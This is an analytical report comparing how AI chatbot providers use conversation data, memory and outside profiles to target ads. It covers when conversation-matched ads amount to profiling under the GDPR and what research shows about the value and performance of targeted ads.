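Microsoft entered this market early. It began placing ads in its chatbot, then called Bing Chat, in 2023. In 2024 it said that Copilot would match ads to the whole conversation instead of the latest message, which moved it from scope 1 to scope 2. Microsoft account holders can turn off personalised ads. The company also says in its privacy statement that it does not target ads based on email, documents, photos or "human-to-human" chat, but this does not cover conversations with Copilot.

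Amazon is unusual because its assistants are part of a shopping business. It launched a shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2024 and soon began including sponsored products in its answers, matched to the conversation. Someone who asks Rufus about running shoes has shown that they are shopping, and Amazon may know which pair they last bought and whether they returned it. Amazon has also acknowledged that it can use requests to its voice assistant, Alexa, to choose ads elsewhere. In July 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that he saw an opportunity for advertising in conversations with Alexa+, a newer version that uses a language model. Customers can switch off what Amazon calls interest-based ads, but they still see other ads.

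Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, runs inside the social network X. In August 2025 Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, and that the money would help cover the cost of chips. The ads were meant to offer a product just when it would solve the user's problem. That is contextual advertising, but X also has its members' posts, likes and follows, so xAI could base ads on users' profiles too, as Meta does.

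### Companies that decline

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has ruled out ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* promises that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and that those answers will not include unrequested product placements.

One of Anthropic's reasons for not showing ads in Claude is that people discuss private matters with it. Anthropic analysed conversations, using a method it says kept the data anonymous, and found that an "appreciable portion" were sensitive or deeply personal, but it gives no figure. This is a reason to keep ads out of those conversations, which a company could do with a filter like OpenAI's if the filter worked well enough.

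Anthropic's argument about incentives is harder to answer. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore stress, habits and surroundings, while one that depended on ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic adds that even ads kept separate from the answers reward a company for holding people's attention, although the most useful conversation may be short. If that is right, the argument applies equally to contextual and profile-based ads, because the incentive comes from the revenue, whatever data is used to select the ad. OpenAI rejects the charge, and Awan told AdExchanger that the company is not using ads to keep people on ChatGPT for longer.

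Anthropic concedes that ads users explicitly choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but objects that advertising, once introduced, tends to spread as companies build it into their revenue targets. Forgoing ads is easier for Anthropic than for some companies because it earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions. It has not ruled out changing its policy, and promises to be open about its reasons if it ever needs to "revisit" the decision.

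Perplexity, whose chatbot answers questions with links to web sources, tried ads but later gave them up. In November 2024 it began showing sponsored follow-up questions beneath its answers. Brands paid for the questions, but Perplexity's software wrote the answers. In April 2025 its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said a planned web browser would help the company learn what people did outside the chatbot, and so build better advertising profiles.

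By February 2026 Perplexity was retreating from ads altogether, and its executives told reporters that ads could make people doubt its answers. Anthropic fears that advertising would change how an assistant behaves, whereas Perplexity feared that users would suspect a change even if there were none. Completely separating ads from answers would deal with Anthropic's sleep example, but it would help Perplexity only if users believed the two were separate.

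### The services side by side

The table below shows which of the five scopes of data each service uses for advertising: the latest message (1), the current thread (2), past chats and memory (3), behaviour towards ads (4) and data from outside the chatbot (5). It excludes customer lists that advertisers upload. A dash means that the answer is not clear from the statements described above.

| Service | Scopes used for ads | Default | Opt-out | Exclusions |
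|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1–2, plus 3–4 with ads personalization | Personalization probably on, except in the EEA and Switzerland | Yes, for 3–4 | No ads near personal health, mental health or politics |
| Meta AI | 3–5 | On in most regions, but not the EU, UK or South Korea | None for AI chats | Does not use health, religion, politics and some other topics to show ads |
| Google AI Mode and AI Overviews | 1–5 | User's interests count unless limited; email and photos only once connected | Yes, through My Ad Center and by disconnecting apps | Does not personalise by health, race, religion or sexual orientation |
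| Gemini app | None | No ads | Not needed | Not needed |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1–2, possibly more | Ads on | Yes, for personalised ads | Does not target by email, files or human-to-human chat |
| Amazon's Rufus and Alexa | 1–2 and 5 | Ads on | Yes, for interest-based ads | – |
| Grok (2025 plan) | 1–2 | – | – | – |
| Claude | None | No ads | Not needed | Not needed |
| Perplexity | None since its retreat in 2026 | No ads | Not needed | Not needed |

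The companies that sell the most advertising use the widest scopes, and their history explains why. Suppose a parent asks which tent would suit a family of four. Meta or Google may already have worked out from other activity that this person has children, lives near the coast and buys mid-priced brands. From the question, they also learn that the parent wants a tent now. This is valuable because profiles are a good record of lasting tastes but a poor guide to when somebody is about to buy. OpenAI learns the timing from the question too, but it has to learn about the children and the budget from this conversation or earlier ones. Past chats and memory are therefore worth more to a company that has no other profile of the user.

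The same difference affects how much an opt-out costs the company. When a ChatGPT user turns off ads personalization, OpenAI can still match an ad to the thread, which often shows exactly what the person wants. Meta shows most of its ads in feeds of posts and videos, where people are not asking for anything, so it relies much more on what it knows about them.

The companies are also converging as they use more kinds of data to target ads. Meta began with outside data and added chats, while OpenAI began with the current conversation and added past chats and ad history. Google already had the search query and a profile, and has since added follow-up questions and, for users who connect them, email and photos. Of the companies that have sold ads in a chatbot, only Perplexity has moved in the other direction, by ending its ad sales.

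The exclusions in the last column are of two kinds. OpenAI restricts where ads may appear, while Meta and Google restrict which facts may be used to choose them. If someone asks a personal question about migraines, ChatGPT is supposed to show no ad. Google promises not to personalise ads on the basis of health, but that does not stop it from matching an ad to the question itself, and Search Engine Land reports that the company has begun a small test of healthcare ads in AI Mode. Google has been more cautious with AI Overviews, where it kept ads away from sensitive subjects, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Overviews To More Countries* (2025). OpenAI also says that it uses only nonsensitive information from past chats, so its stated exclusions are the broadest of the three.

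## When does matching ads to a long conversation become profiling?

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) uses the term "generic ads" for the ads that people in Europe see if they refuse personalised ones. OpenAI chooses these ads using the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device. The term fits the example in Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, in which someone asks for help choosing a mattress and an ad may appear next to the answer. It is much less accurate for an ad chosen using a 300-message chat that covers the user's job, children and savings.

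Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Matching ads to a conversation becomes profiling when the system infers something about the user, not just the topic of their question. A long thread gives it many more chances to do this than a search query does. An ad that draws on nothing outside a single thread is contextual, but it can still involve profiling.

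### From a query to a person

A search for "cheap flights Lisbon May" reveals a destination, a month and a wish to save money. Someone planning the same trip with a chatbot may also mention two school-age children, a partner with a bad knee, a $2,000 budget and a fear of losing their job before the summer, because these details lead to a better answer. Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president for monetization, has said that ads had never before entered "as intimate an environment as ChatGPT", according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*.

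Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, measured how much people reveal to ChatGPT. They collected complete chat histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and had a language model label the volunteers' 1.24 million messages. About a third of the messages contained personal information. Of those, a quarter concerned work or education, 19% habits and lifestyle, 12% mood or personality, 6% money and 4% family life. Less than 2% directly stated age or gender, so people mostly revealed themselves while asking for help with something else.

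Volunteers also kept sending these messages. On average, the first half of a volunteer's history contained 52% of them and the second half 48%. A longer record therefore contains more of these messages, roughly in proportion to its length.

An ad system that reads such a thread has to interpret it. In OpenAI's Yosemite example, which Search Engine Journal retells, the user asks one question about a park and another about a brand. To write "shoes appropriate for hiking trip" from those questions, the orchestrator has to guess that the user plans to hike, may not have the right shoes and might buy some before leaving.

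Few people would mind that guess, but they would mind some others made the same way. Suppose a user first asks how to arrange several months away from work and then asks about loose-fitting dresses. A system that connects the two questions might write "maternity workwear". It can do this without opening an older chat, so turning off ads personalization does not protect the user from it.

### How weak clues add up

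A long thread can reveal something that no single message does, because weak clues combine. In the example below, which uses invented figures, 2% of users are pregnant. Each message has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that message is among pregnant users than among everyone else.

| Message | Likelihood ratio | Odds of pregnancy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 49 | 2% |
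| A question about which soft cheeses are pasteurised | 5 | 5 to 49 | 9% |
| A request to replace running with swimming in a training plan | 4 | 20 to 49 | 29% |
| A search for work trousers with a stretchy waist | 3 | 60 to 49 | 55% |

Multiplying the starting odds by each ratio gives 1/49 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 60/49, which is a probability of 60 ÷ (60 + 49), or about 55%. Each message is innocuous and, on its own, has several more probable explanations, but together they make pregnancy more likely than not.

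The result assumes the three messages are independent, which they may not be. Someone who has put on weight might want both gentler exercise and looser trousers, so the third message adds less once the system has counted the second. If the third message's ratio fell from 3 to 1.5, the probability of pregnancy would be 38%. If the ratio stayed at 3 but only 0.2% of users were pregnant, the probability would be about 11%.

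A guess that is wrong 45% of the time could be very useful to an advertiser, even though it would be useless to a doctor. By advertising to users guessed to be pregnant, a company that sells prams would reach about 27 times as many pregnant people per ad as it would by choosing users at random. It can tolerate the errors because a wasted ad costs little, or nothing if the company pays only for clicks and the user doesn't click.

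A language model could go directly from the three messages to a query for maternity trousers, without doing this arithmetic or even producing the word "pregnant". The user would see the same ad either way, so it would be odd to say the system had profiled them only if that word appeared in a log.

The example also shows a difficulty for OpenAI's sensitive-topic filter. None of the three messages is obviously about personal health, so the filter would have to infer the pregnancy to recognise that the thread is sensitive.

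### What language models can infer in practice

Zaman and Garimella tested what a model can infer about people without obvious clues. They used Llama 3.3, a freely available model from Meta, to remove messages in which people directly stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then gave the same model the remaining messages from each person's history in order, starting with the first 5%, then the first 10%, and so on. At each step, the model predicted the person's age bracket, gender and country. The researchers checked these predictions against the details of 1,057 volunteers.

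The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong labels and missed cases. The last column covers only people whom the model labelled correctly and kept labelling correctly as it read more.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Language model | Median share of history needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 | 5% |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 | 70% |

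The results for country and gender are less impressive than they look. The model scored highest on country, but this is the least useful result to an ad system, which can already get a user's country from their device's internet address. The Brazilians were also easy to identify because they wrote in Portuguese. The study's figures imply that the model identified the gender of 76% of the volunteers correctly, but guessing "male" every time would have been right for about 66%, since two-thirds of them were men.

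The study also covers whole chat histories, whereas a thread-matched ad draws on one conversation. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because the volunteers had written roughly a thousand messages each on average. 5% of a history is therefore about 50 messages, which would make a long but not exceptional thread. Those 50 messages probably covered more subjects than one thread would, which would have made the guessing easier.

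In other ways, the experiment probably understates what an ad system could infer. The filter had removed the most revealing messages, which an ad system could read. The model's input also excluded the chatbot's replies, which often restate what a user needs. Llama 3.3, released in 2024, is also much weaker than OpenAI's current models.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign of a man and identified only half of the women correctly. It treated fluent English as a sign of an American and missed nearly half of the Pakistanis. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. An ad system that made the same mistakes would show men's clothes to women who write software. A wrong guess about someone is still an evaluation of them, so inaccurate guesses can still be profiling, and the errors cause additional harm.

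The researchers also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian volunteers. ChatGPT conversations best predicted age, education and voting preference, while Google or YouTube searches better predicted gender, religion and income. Most of the differences are small, and the sample is too. Still, conversations seem to be about as revealing as the search histories that advertisers have used to profile people for two decades.

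#### What the ads themselves reveal

An ad can also reveal the inference behind it. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) studied 435,314 ads that 891 Australian volunteers saw on Facebook between 2021 and 2023, using a browser plug-in that recorded the ads. The researchers gave a language model only descriptions of the ads a person had seen and asked it to guess six things about that person, including gender, age, income and preferred political party.

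The model guessed gender correctly 59% of the time from the ads in a single session (about seven on average), compared with 50% by chance. Using all the ads a person had seen, it guessed gender correctly 75% of the time, was off by less than one age bracket on average, and named the right political party for 40% of people, compared with 20% for random guesses weighted by national figures. It did little better than chance at guessing income bracket.

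Stronger models can infer gender from fewer ads. On a sample of 100 sessions, GPT-5 identified gender correctly 76% of the time, compared with 60% for the study's main model. Six people shown the same ads averaged 74%.

Facebook had chosen those ads using profiles, so the study does not show that thread-matched ads would reveal as much. A single ad for hiking shoes reveals little more than that someone may go hiking, but an ad for maternity trousers reveals a good deal more to anyone who can see the screen. Chen and colleagues are most worried about browser extensions, such as ad blockers and coupon finders, because many already have permission to read the pages users visit. Even if OpenAI deleted an inference as soon as it had chosen an ad, the ad would still reveal that inference.

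### Testing thread-matched ads against the legal definition

The best-known legal definition of profiling is in Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers any automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", as quoted in DataIQ's *Industry vows to fight GDPR clampdown on data profiling*. The definition's examples of what a company might analyse or predict are performance at work, economic situation, health, personal preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location and movements. According to JD Supra, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, recommends a nearly identical definition that mentions machine learning.

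According to National Law Review, the Article 29 Working Party divided the definition of profiling into three elements: the processing must be automated, use personal data, and be intended to evaluate personal aspects of someone.

Thread-matched ads clearly meet the first element, because a language model reads the conversation. They also meet the second, by OpenAI's own account. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* explains that personalised ads count as processing personal data, and OpenAI's Europe policy shows that generic ads do too. The table at the end of the policy includes "context of the current chat" among the types of personal data that OpenAI processes to show generic ads.

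People can reasonably disagree about the third element. Read literally, it covers almost everything. "Interests" are among the examples, and showing an ad for tennis rackets below a search for tennis rackets depends on a prediction that the searcher is interested in them. If that is enough, nearly all contextual advertising to an identifiable person is profiling, and the word no longer distinguishes profile-based advertising from contextual advertising. The Working Party cannot have thought so in 2010, when it treated ads matched to a search query as contextual.

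A narrower reading works better, in which profiling requires the system to assess the person and not only interpret their request. For example, the user who wants marathon shoes has set a limit of $120. If the system looks for shoes under $120, it is following an instruction. But if it concludes from the same sentence that the user is short of money and will respond to a clearance sale, it has evaluated their economic situation.

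By this test, the Yosemite query is a borderline case. The user did not state the predicted purpose, but the prediction is modest and close to what they asked. The pregnancy inference is clearly profiling, because it concerns the user's health and has almost nothing to do with trousers or cheese.

ChatGPT has to make many of the same inferences to answer well, and few users would object to that. For example, good advice on what to pack for Yosemite depends on guessing that the person will hike. The user asked for that advice, but when the ad system uses the same guess, it also serves a company that wants to sell them something, which they did not ask for.

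According to National Law Review, an organisation can be profiling people even if it does nothing with the results. A system that infers that a user is pregnant has therefore profiled that user even if it shows no ad. A filter that recognises signs of depression in order to withhold ads has also profiled the user. Some profiling protects people, which is a good reason to consider whether a system profiles users separately from whether it harms them.

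### Does it matter if the system forgets?

A defender of thread-matched ads could accept all of this and still argue that the harm is small. A shop assistant also guesses what customers can afford and steers them towards a particular shelf, but forgets them once they leave. Much of the harm of profiling comes from keeping a record. A company can hold it for years under a person's name, combine it with other records and use it for new purposes, and hackers can steal it. Those dangers mostly disappear if an ad system discards its inference after picking an ad.

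This reply is largely right. The fictional Joe Smith saw an ad for golf holidays on a news site because the network had kept a record of his earlier browsing. A system that kept no record could not have used that browsing to target him there, and it would have had no record to sell or hand over to a court.

Advertising can cause some harms even if the chatbot keeps no record of the conversation. A person who has spent an hour asking how to delay a rent payment is most likely to accept an expensive loan during that hour, and an ad can reach them before the conversation ends. Ads that rely on stereotyped guesses about the user or reveal private information also do harm immediately.

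The reply also depends on the system not keeping what the user wrote, which is only partly true of ChatGPT. OpenAI keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, and then normally removes it within 30 days. The thread is therefore a stored record, linked to an account if the user is logged in. When a user returns in June to a thread they began in January, the system can again use everything they wrote in January.

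The ads personalization setting therefore protects some people much more than others. Suppose Ana and Ben have both turned it off. Ana starts a new thread for every question, so each ad can draw on only a few messages. Ben has used one thread for everything since January, including recipes, a job search and an argument with his landlord. Unless OpenAI limits how far back its ad system reads, Ben's ads can draw on most of a year of his messages. His thread is effectively a profile, though he may well believe he has opted out of having one.

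Chatbots can also keep facts about a user after a conversation ends. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested copies of their data from OpenAI and donated them. ChatGPT had saved 96% of these memories without an explicit request to remember something.

About half of the memories (52%) contained psychological information, such as one user's fear of failure, particularly in major career decisions. Seven percent contained information in the categories that the GDPR protects most strictly, such as health and religion. More than a third of the participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI says that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless users ask. These figures are approximate, because a language model labelled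 the memories and agreed with human checkers on the legal categories only 74% of the time.

When ads personalization is on, a remark first used as context can become part of a profile within days, without the user doing anything. The reply about forgetting then no longer applies.

A click on an ad further weakens the distinction between contextual advertising and profiling, even if the ad was purely contextual. In the traffic that Buchodi recorded, the advertiser's site stored an identifier from the ad in the user's browser for 30 days and sent it back to OpenAI with each later event it reported. This can connect an ad chosen from one conversation to what the person does afterwards on another company's site.

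### Four criteria

Whether a case is trivial or serious depends on how much text the system reads, what it infers, what it keeps afterwards and what it links the result to. The table applies these four criteria to four hypothetical ads.

| Ad | Text read | What the system infers | What persists | Joined to | Profiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes, below a question about running shoes | One message | The subject of the question | Nothing | Nothing | No |
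| Hiking shoes, after questions about Yosemite and a shoe brand | Two questions | An unstated purpose | Nothing | Nothing | Borderline |
| Maternity trousers, after the three messages in the pregnancy example | A long thread | A pregnancy | Nothing | Nothing | Yes, but with limited harm |
| Maternity trousers, a month later, in a chat about tax | Earlier threads | A pregnancy | The inference | An account and its ad history | Yes, with much greater harm |

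Whether matching ads to a conversation counts as profiling should depend on what the system infers. The amount of text is a useful warning sign but a poor test by itself. One message from someone who is 12 weeks pregnant and needs a coat reveals more than 300 messages about spreadsheet formulas. An ad for a maternity coat would match that request, although the subject might be sensitive enough to rule out any ad. How much harm can follow depends on whether the system stores the inference and combines it with other data, because a guess that affects one ad can then be treated as a fact and affect many.

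Inference is also the hardest of the four to check, because it happens inside OpenAI's systems. Outside researchers could still test for it by turning personalization off and ending many threads with the same question, such as which winter coat to buy, while varying only the earlier messages. Only some threads would contain unrelated clues to pregnancy, debt or age. If the ads changed only when the earlier messages were about coats or cold weather, the system would be matching text. If threads with the pregnancy clues drew noticeably more ads for maternity coats, it would be profiling the people who wrote them.

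## How much more are ads worth when they draw on a profile?

The more a profile raises the price of an ad, the more revenue a chatbot company gives up by promising to use only the current thread. If profiles doubled the price, that promise would cost the company half its ad revenue, and it would be under constant pressure to use more data. Researchers have studied this question for web ads for more than 15 years, and their estimates of the increase run from about 4% to more than 100%. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for a chatbot.

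### What the web studies found

The first large study, Goldfarb and Tucker's *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011), measured how well ads work, which is only indirectly related to their price. It used surveys about 9,596 banner campaigns that ran between 2001 and 2008. For each campaign, a research firm showed the ad to about half of a target group, chosen at random, and showed the rest a placebo, usually a charity ad. The firm then asked both groups how likely they were to buy the product, collecting 3.3 million responses across all the campaigns. While the surveys were running, in 2003 and 2004, five European countries introduced privacy rules that made it harder to follow people from site to site.

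Before the rules, seeing an ad raised the share of Europeans who said they were likely to buy the product by 2.6 percentage points. Afterwards the increase was 1.7 points smaller, a 65% drop. Ads outside Europe did not become less effective over the same period. Europeans who visited sites outside Europe also responded to ads as before, so a general change in European attitudes is an unlikely explanation. But the effect was small even before the rules, and people often don't buy what they say they will.

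The result that matters most for chatbots is that ads on news sites and other general-interest sites lost much of their effect, while ads on travel and parenting sites lost far less. Visiting a parenting site already suggests an interest in prams, so the advertiser has less need for a record of what else the visitor has read.

Later studies looked at revenue. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du studied an industry scheme that lets Americans opt out of behavioural advertising. INFORMS's *Researchers Find that Cookies Increase Ad Revenue for Online Publishers* (2020), a summary by the paper's publisher, reports that ads for people who had opted out earned 52% less than comparable ads for everyone else, a loss of about $8.58 in ad spending for each person who opted out. But these people accounted for only 0.23% of ad views and were probably more technically skilled than average, so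 the result may not apply to everyone else.

Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers’ Revenues*, reached a very different answer. They analysed millions of ads that one large media company sold across its websites in a week, some shown to visitors with a tracking cookie and some to visitors without one. After they adjusted for other differences, such as device and location, a cookie raised the company's revenue by only about 4%, or $0.00008 per ad. A thousand ads that would have earned about $2 without cookies earned 8 cents more with them.

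*Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (Ravichandran and Korula, 2019) describes a later experiment by Google. For 96 days, Google disabled tracking cookies for a small, randomly chosen fraction of users on sites that sold ads through its system. Among the 500 largest publishers (the companies that own the sites), revenue from those users fell by an average of 52% and a median of 64%. For news publishers, the average fall was 62%. Users without cookies also clicked to close ads 21% more often. Google sells behavioural advertising and had an interest in this result, but its study has the strongest design of the three revenue studies because it assigned users at random.

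The table puts the three results on the same scale. If an ad earns $100 with a profile and $48 without one, removing the profile cuts revenue by 52%, but adding it raises revenue by 108%.

| Study | What it compared | Loss without a profile | Gain from a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, Shriver and Du | Americans who had opted out and those who had not | 52% | 108% |
| Marotta and colleagues | Visitors to one company's sites, with and without a cookie | 4% | 4% |
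| Ravichandran and Korula | Randomly chosen users on 500 publishers' sites | 52% | 108% |

### Why the estimates differ so much

One reason is that advertisers and publishers can see different prices for the same ad, because companies between them take a share. Suppose an advertiser pays $2.50 for a thousand untargeted views and $4 for a thousand targeted ones. If the intermediaries keep $0.50 in the first case and $1.92 in the second, the advertiser pays 60% more for targeting, but the publisher's income rises only 4%, from $2 to $2.08. Marotta and colleagues raise this possibility but had data only on the publisher's side.

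OpenAI owns the site, the profile and the auction, so when it sells an ad directly, it keeps all of any premium. The 4% figure may therefore understate what a profile is worth to OpenAI.

A profile can also lower the price of an ad, because the winner of a second-price auction pays only enough to beat the runner-up. If a profile shows that someone wants left-handed golf clubs, the one shop that stocks them may bid a lot, but it will pay little if nobody else bids. Laub, Miller and Skiera (2024), in *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, call this a "thin market". Profiles raise revenue overall only if higher bids outweigh weaker competition, which can differ between publishers, so a result from a single media company is hard to generalise. Ravichandran and Korula make this objection to the 4% estimate, and add that cookies may have influenced some of the factors the researchers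 adjusted for.

The 52% estimates have the opposite weakness, because both come from small groups of untracked users in a market where almost everyone else was trackable. An advertiser that wanted an audience of golfers could ignore the untracked users and buy the same audience elsewhere. If nobody were trackable, some of that money would return to contextual ads, and some might leave the web altogether. Ravichandran and Korula acknowledge that they did not measure how advertisers would move their budgets.

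*Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues* (Kircher, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) did look for such shifts. It followed ad prices on US websites from nine months before to a year after September 2020, when Apple blocked tracking cookies in every browser on the iPhone. Android phones and most desktop computers remained trackable. On the average site, the price of an iPhone ad fell by only 1.2% relative to an Android ad, although large sites lost more. The price of desktop ads rose by 3.7% relative to ads in Safari on Macs, most of which were already hard to track. Both changes had faded by the summer of 2021.

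Kircher and colleagues think that prices recovered because the industry found other ways to track people. If so, advertisers were paying for profiles again, and the recovery doesn't mean that profiles hardly matter. The study shows that blocking one tracking method for some users costs publishers little in the long run, but it doesn't show what ads would earn if nobody could build profiles by any method.

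### Does this carry over to chatbots?

OpenAI's ad revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in November. If the web estimates applied to that revenue, between $77 million and just over $1 billion a year would depend on profiles. There are good reasons to expect the share to be different in a chatbot.

A profile is most useful when the page or conversation around an ad reveals little about what the reader wants. Suppose 1 in 100 readers of a news site wants running shoes, and profiles can pick out a group in which 1 in 10 does. Ads aimed at that group reach ten times as many likely buyers per view. A user who asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy almost certainly wants running shoes, so a profile can only help to choose between them. Travel and parenting sites had only small losses after Europe's privacy rules, which supports this argument because a question to a chatbot is usually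 more specific than the subject of a website.

However, many of the conversations that carry ads are not about buying anything. PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search* (2026) reports figures from the data company Similarweb, which sells a tool for tracking ChatGPT ads. By its count, 83% of the queries that led to ads in ChatGPT would not have triggered an ad on Google Shopping, and in 41% of the moments when ads appeared, the user was only doing research. The 83% figure probably exaggerates the difference between ChatGPT and traditional search, because Google Shopping mainly advertises retail goods, whereas eight of ChatGPT's ten biggest advertisers sold business software or productivity tools. An ordinary search for their products might not have triggered a Shopping ad either.

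Similarweb also found that 46% of users who started a conversation with no sign of wanting to buy something showed one before it ended. Over three weeks in May and June, the median turn at which leading advertisers' ads appeared rose from the seventh or eighth to between the 14th and the 22nd. By then, the conversation may contain most of what an advertiser would want from a profile.

The biggest commercial benefit of past chats may be that they create more places for ads. The analyst firm New Street Research assumes that 20% of ChatGPT conversations will carry ads this year, according to Digiday's *In graphic detail*. In OpenAI's example, a record that the user wants hiking shoes lets OpenAI sell an ad beside a request to revise a work email, where a purely contextual system has little to advertise. The web studies don't measure this benefit because they compare the prices of ads that would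 have appeared anyway.

Past behaviour can also improve click predictions when a user's need is obvious. *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026) found that users who had clicked on more ads were more likely to click on the next one. A company that charges by the click can earn more by showing ads to habitual clickers, even if the ads are no more useful to them than to other users.

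A profile might also help with the wording, since OpenAI can rewrite an ad for each user. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) tested ads that a language model had tailored to personality traits. Ads written for people open to new experiences got an average purchase-intention score of 4.14 among people they matched, compared with 3.69 among people they did not. Ads tailored to neuroticism brought no significant gain. The experiment measured intentions rather than purchases, and it did not test profiles a chatbot had built from conversations.

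### OpenAI's claim that identity "matters less"

OpenAI's public position, as executive Samantha Jacobson puts it, is that who a person is "matters less" than what they are trying to do. She went further in another remark quoted by Digiday, saying "It doesn't really matter who I am".

OpenAI has used more than the user's current intent to choose ads since it launched them in February. At launch, it said it matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. It therefore judged this history worth using before it had any results from advertisers.

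In April, OpenAI's tool for buying ads had no demographic targeting and no way to choose an audience, according to Digiday's *A closer look at OpenAI’s ads manager*. In August, OpenAI added custom audiences (uploaded customer lists), according to TechCentral.ie. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* reports that advertisers had complained about the lack of targeting. Colleen Coulter, who leads ad solutions at OpenAI, called the complaints "feedback" and said that custom audiences unlock "an entirely new layer of relevance". Jacobson made her remarks in October, after OpenAI had added custom audiences.

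Her claim could still be true, because something that matters less can still matter. A user's question may be the best single guide to which ad to show, even if a customer list adds a fact that the question leaves out. For example, a user who asks about running shoes is unlikely to mention that they bought a pair from a particular shop last week, and that shop would prefer not to pay to reach them. But the claim is also a sales pitch, because, as Digiday points out, a company that limits what advertisers can learn about its users needs advertisers to believe that intent is worth more than identity.

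### How ChatGPT's ads have performed

Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S.* reports a study by the marketing agency Graphite, based on Similarweb data up to mid-September. In the United States, ChatGPT users clicked the ad in 0.73% of the replies that carried one, compared with 0.74% in the United Kingdom and 1.91% in Brazil.

Visitors from ChatGPT ads are less likely to buy than visitors from paid Google search ads. The most detailed evidence comes from an October 2026 working paper by marketing researchers Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze. They compared visits from the two sources on 102 sites that fully tracked their sales. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* gives the results for US traffic.

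| | ChatGPT ads | Paid Google search |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |
| Visits that led to a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |

Of the 87 advertisers that used both channels, 84 earned less per visit from ChatGPT. For 73 advertisers, ChatGPT ads brought a combined 18,726 visits and no sales. At the average rate for search ads, that many visits would have led to about 219 purchases. One advertiser accounted for 66% of all purchases from ChatGPT ads, and the gap between the channels would be wider without it.

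The researchers also estimated what a ChatGPT click is worth. The median price of a search click in their cost data was $0.72, and a ChatGPT visit brought in 36% as much revenue as a search visit, so advertisers would get the same return on both if a ChatGPT click cost about $0.26. The estimate depends heavily on one advertiser, so the plausible range is wide, from $0.05 to $0.57. Even the top of that range is far below the $3 to $5 that OpenAI recommends as a starting bid.

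A less reliable comparison, from a university press release, puts the return on each dollar of advertising at $0.52 for ChatGPT and $3.40 for Google search. The ChatGPT figure combines the measured revenue with the price per click that a single account paid, $1.72, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads*.

The comparison is descriptive because advertisers chose whether to buy ChatGPT ads. The data end on 22 August, when custom audiences were new. Kaiser is a scientific adviser to Grips Intelligence, which supplied the data free of charge, according to *Reklama w ChatGPT daje sklepom w USA o 64 proc. mniej przychodu*, an article on a Polish media news site. The researchers say the company had no influence on the study.

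Advertisers' own accounts are more varied:

- The monitoring firm Adthena collected results from 30 large brands between July and September. It found that 52% struggled to recover what they spent, 26% matched or beat their results on Google Ads and 22% had mixed results, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast*.
- One advertiser in the early trial got results close to those of Google search ads that don't target a brand name, Digiday's *As OpenAI’s ChatGPT ad delivery improves* reports. In the same trial, another managed to spend only $2,500 of a $250,000 commitment in four weeks, because so few ads appeared.
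- The French agency Webloom ran campaigns for eight advertisers in September. None earned back more in sales than it spent, and all four that wanted sales leads suspended their tests, according to Journal du Net's *ChatGPT Ads*.
- OpenAI cites an online retailer that earned three times what it spent over 28 days. It chose this example itself, and it has published no benchmarks for advertisers in general.

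Prices have varied just as widely. Search Engine Journal's *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* found that advertisers paid from less than $3 to $13 per click. A thousand views cost about $60 at launch, and some buyers were offered them for as little as $15 in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. Webloom's clients paid €9 to €10 per thousand views in September.

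Measurement errors may explain some of the weak results, though such errors can also make ads look more effective than they are. Webloom found that ChatGPT's reports showed up to twice as many conversions as its clients' own records. It also saw Google searches for some clients' brands rise by 10% to 30% during the campaigns. If people see an ad in ChatGPT, later search for the brand on Google and buy, last-touch attribution credits the sale to Google. Kaiser and Schulze looked for extra visits through other channels and found none, but their test could have detected only a large increase.

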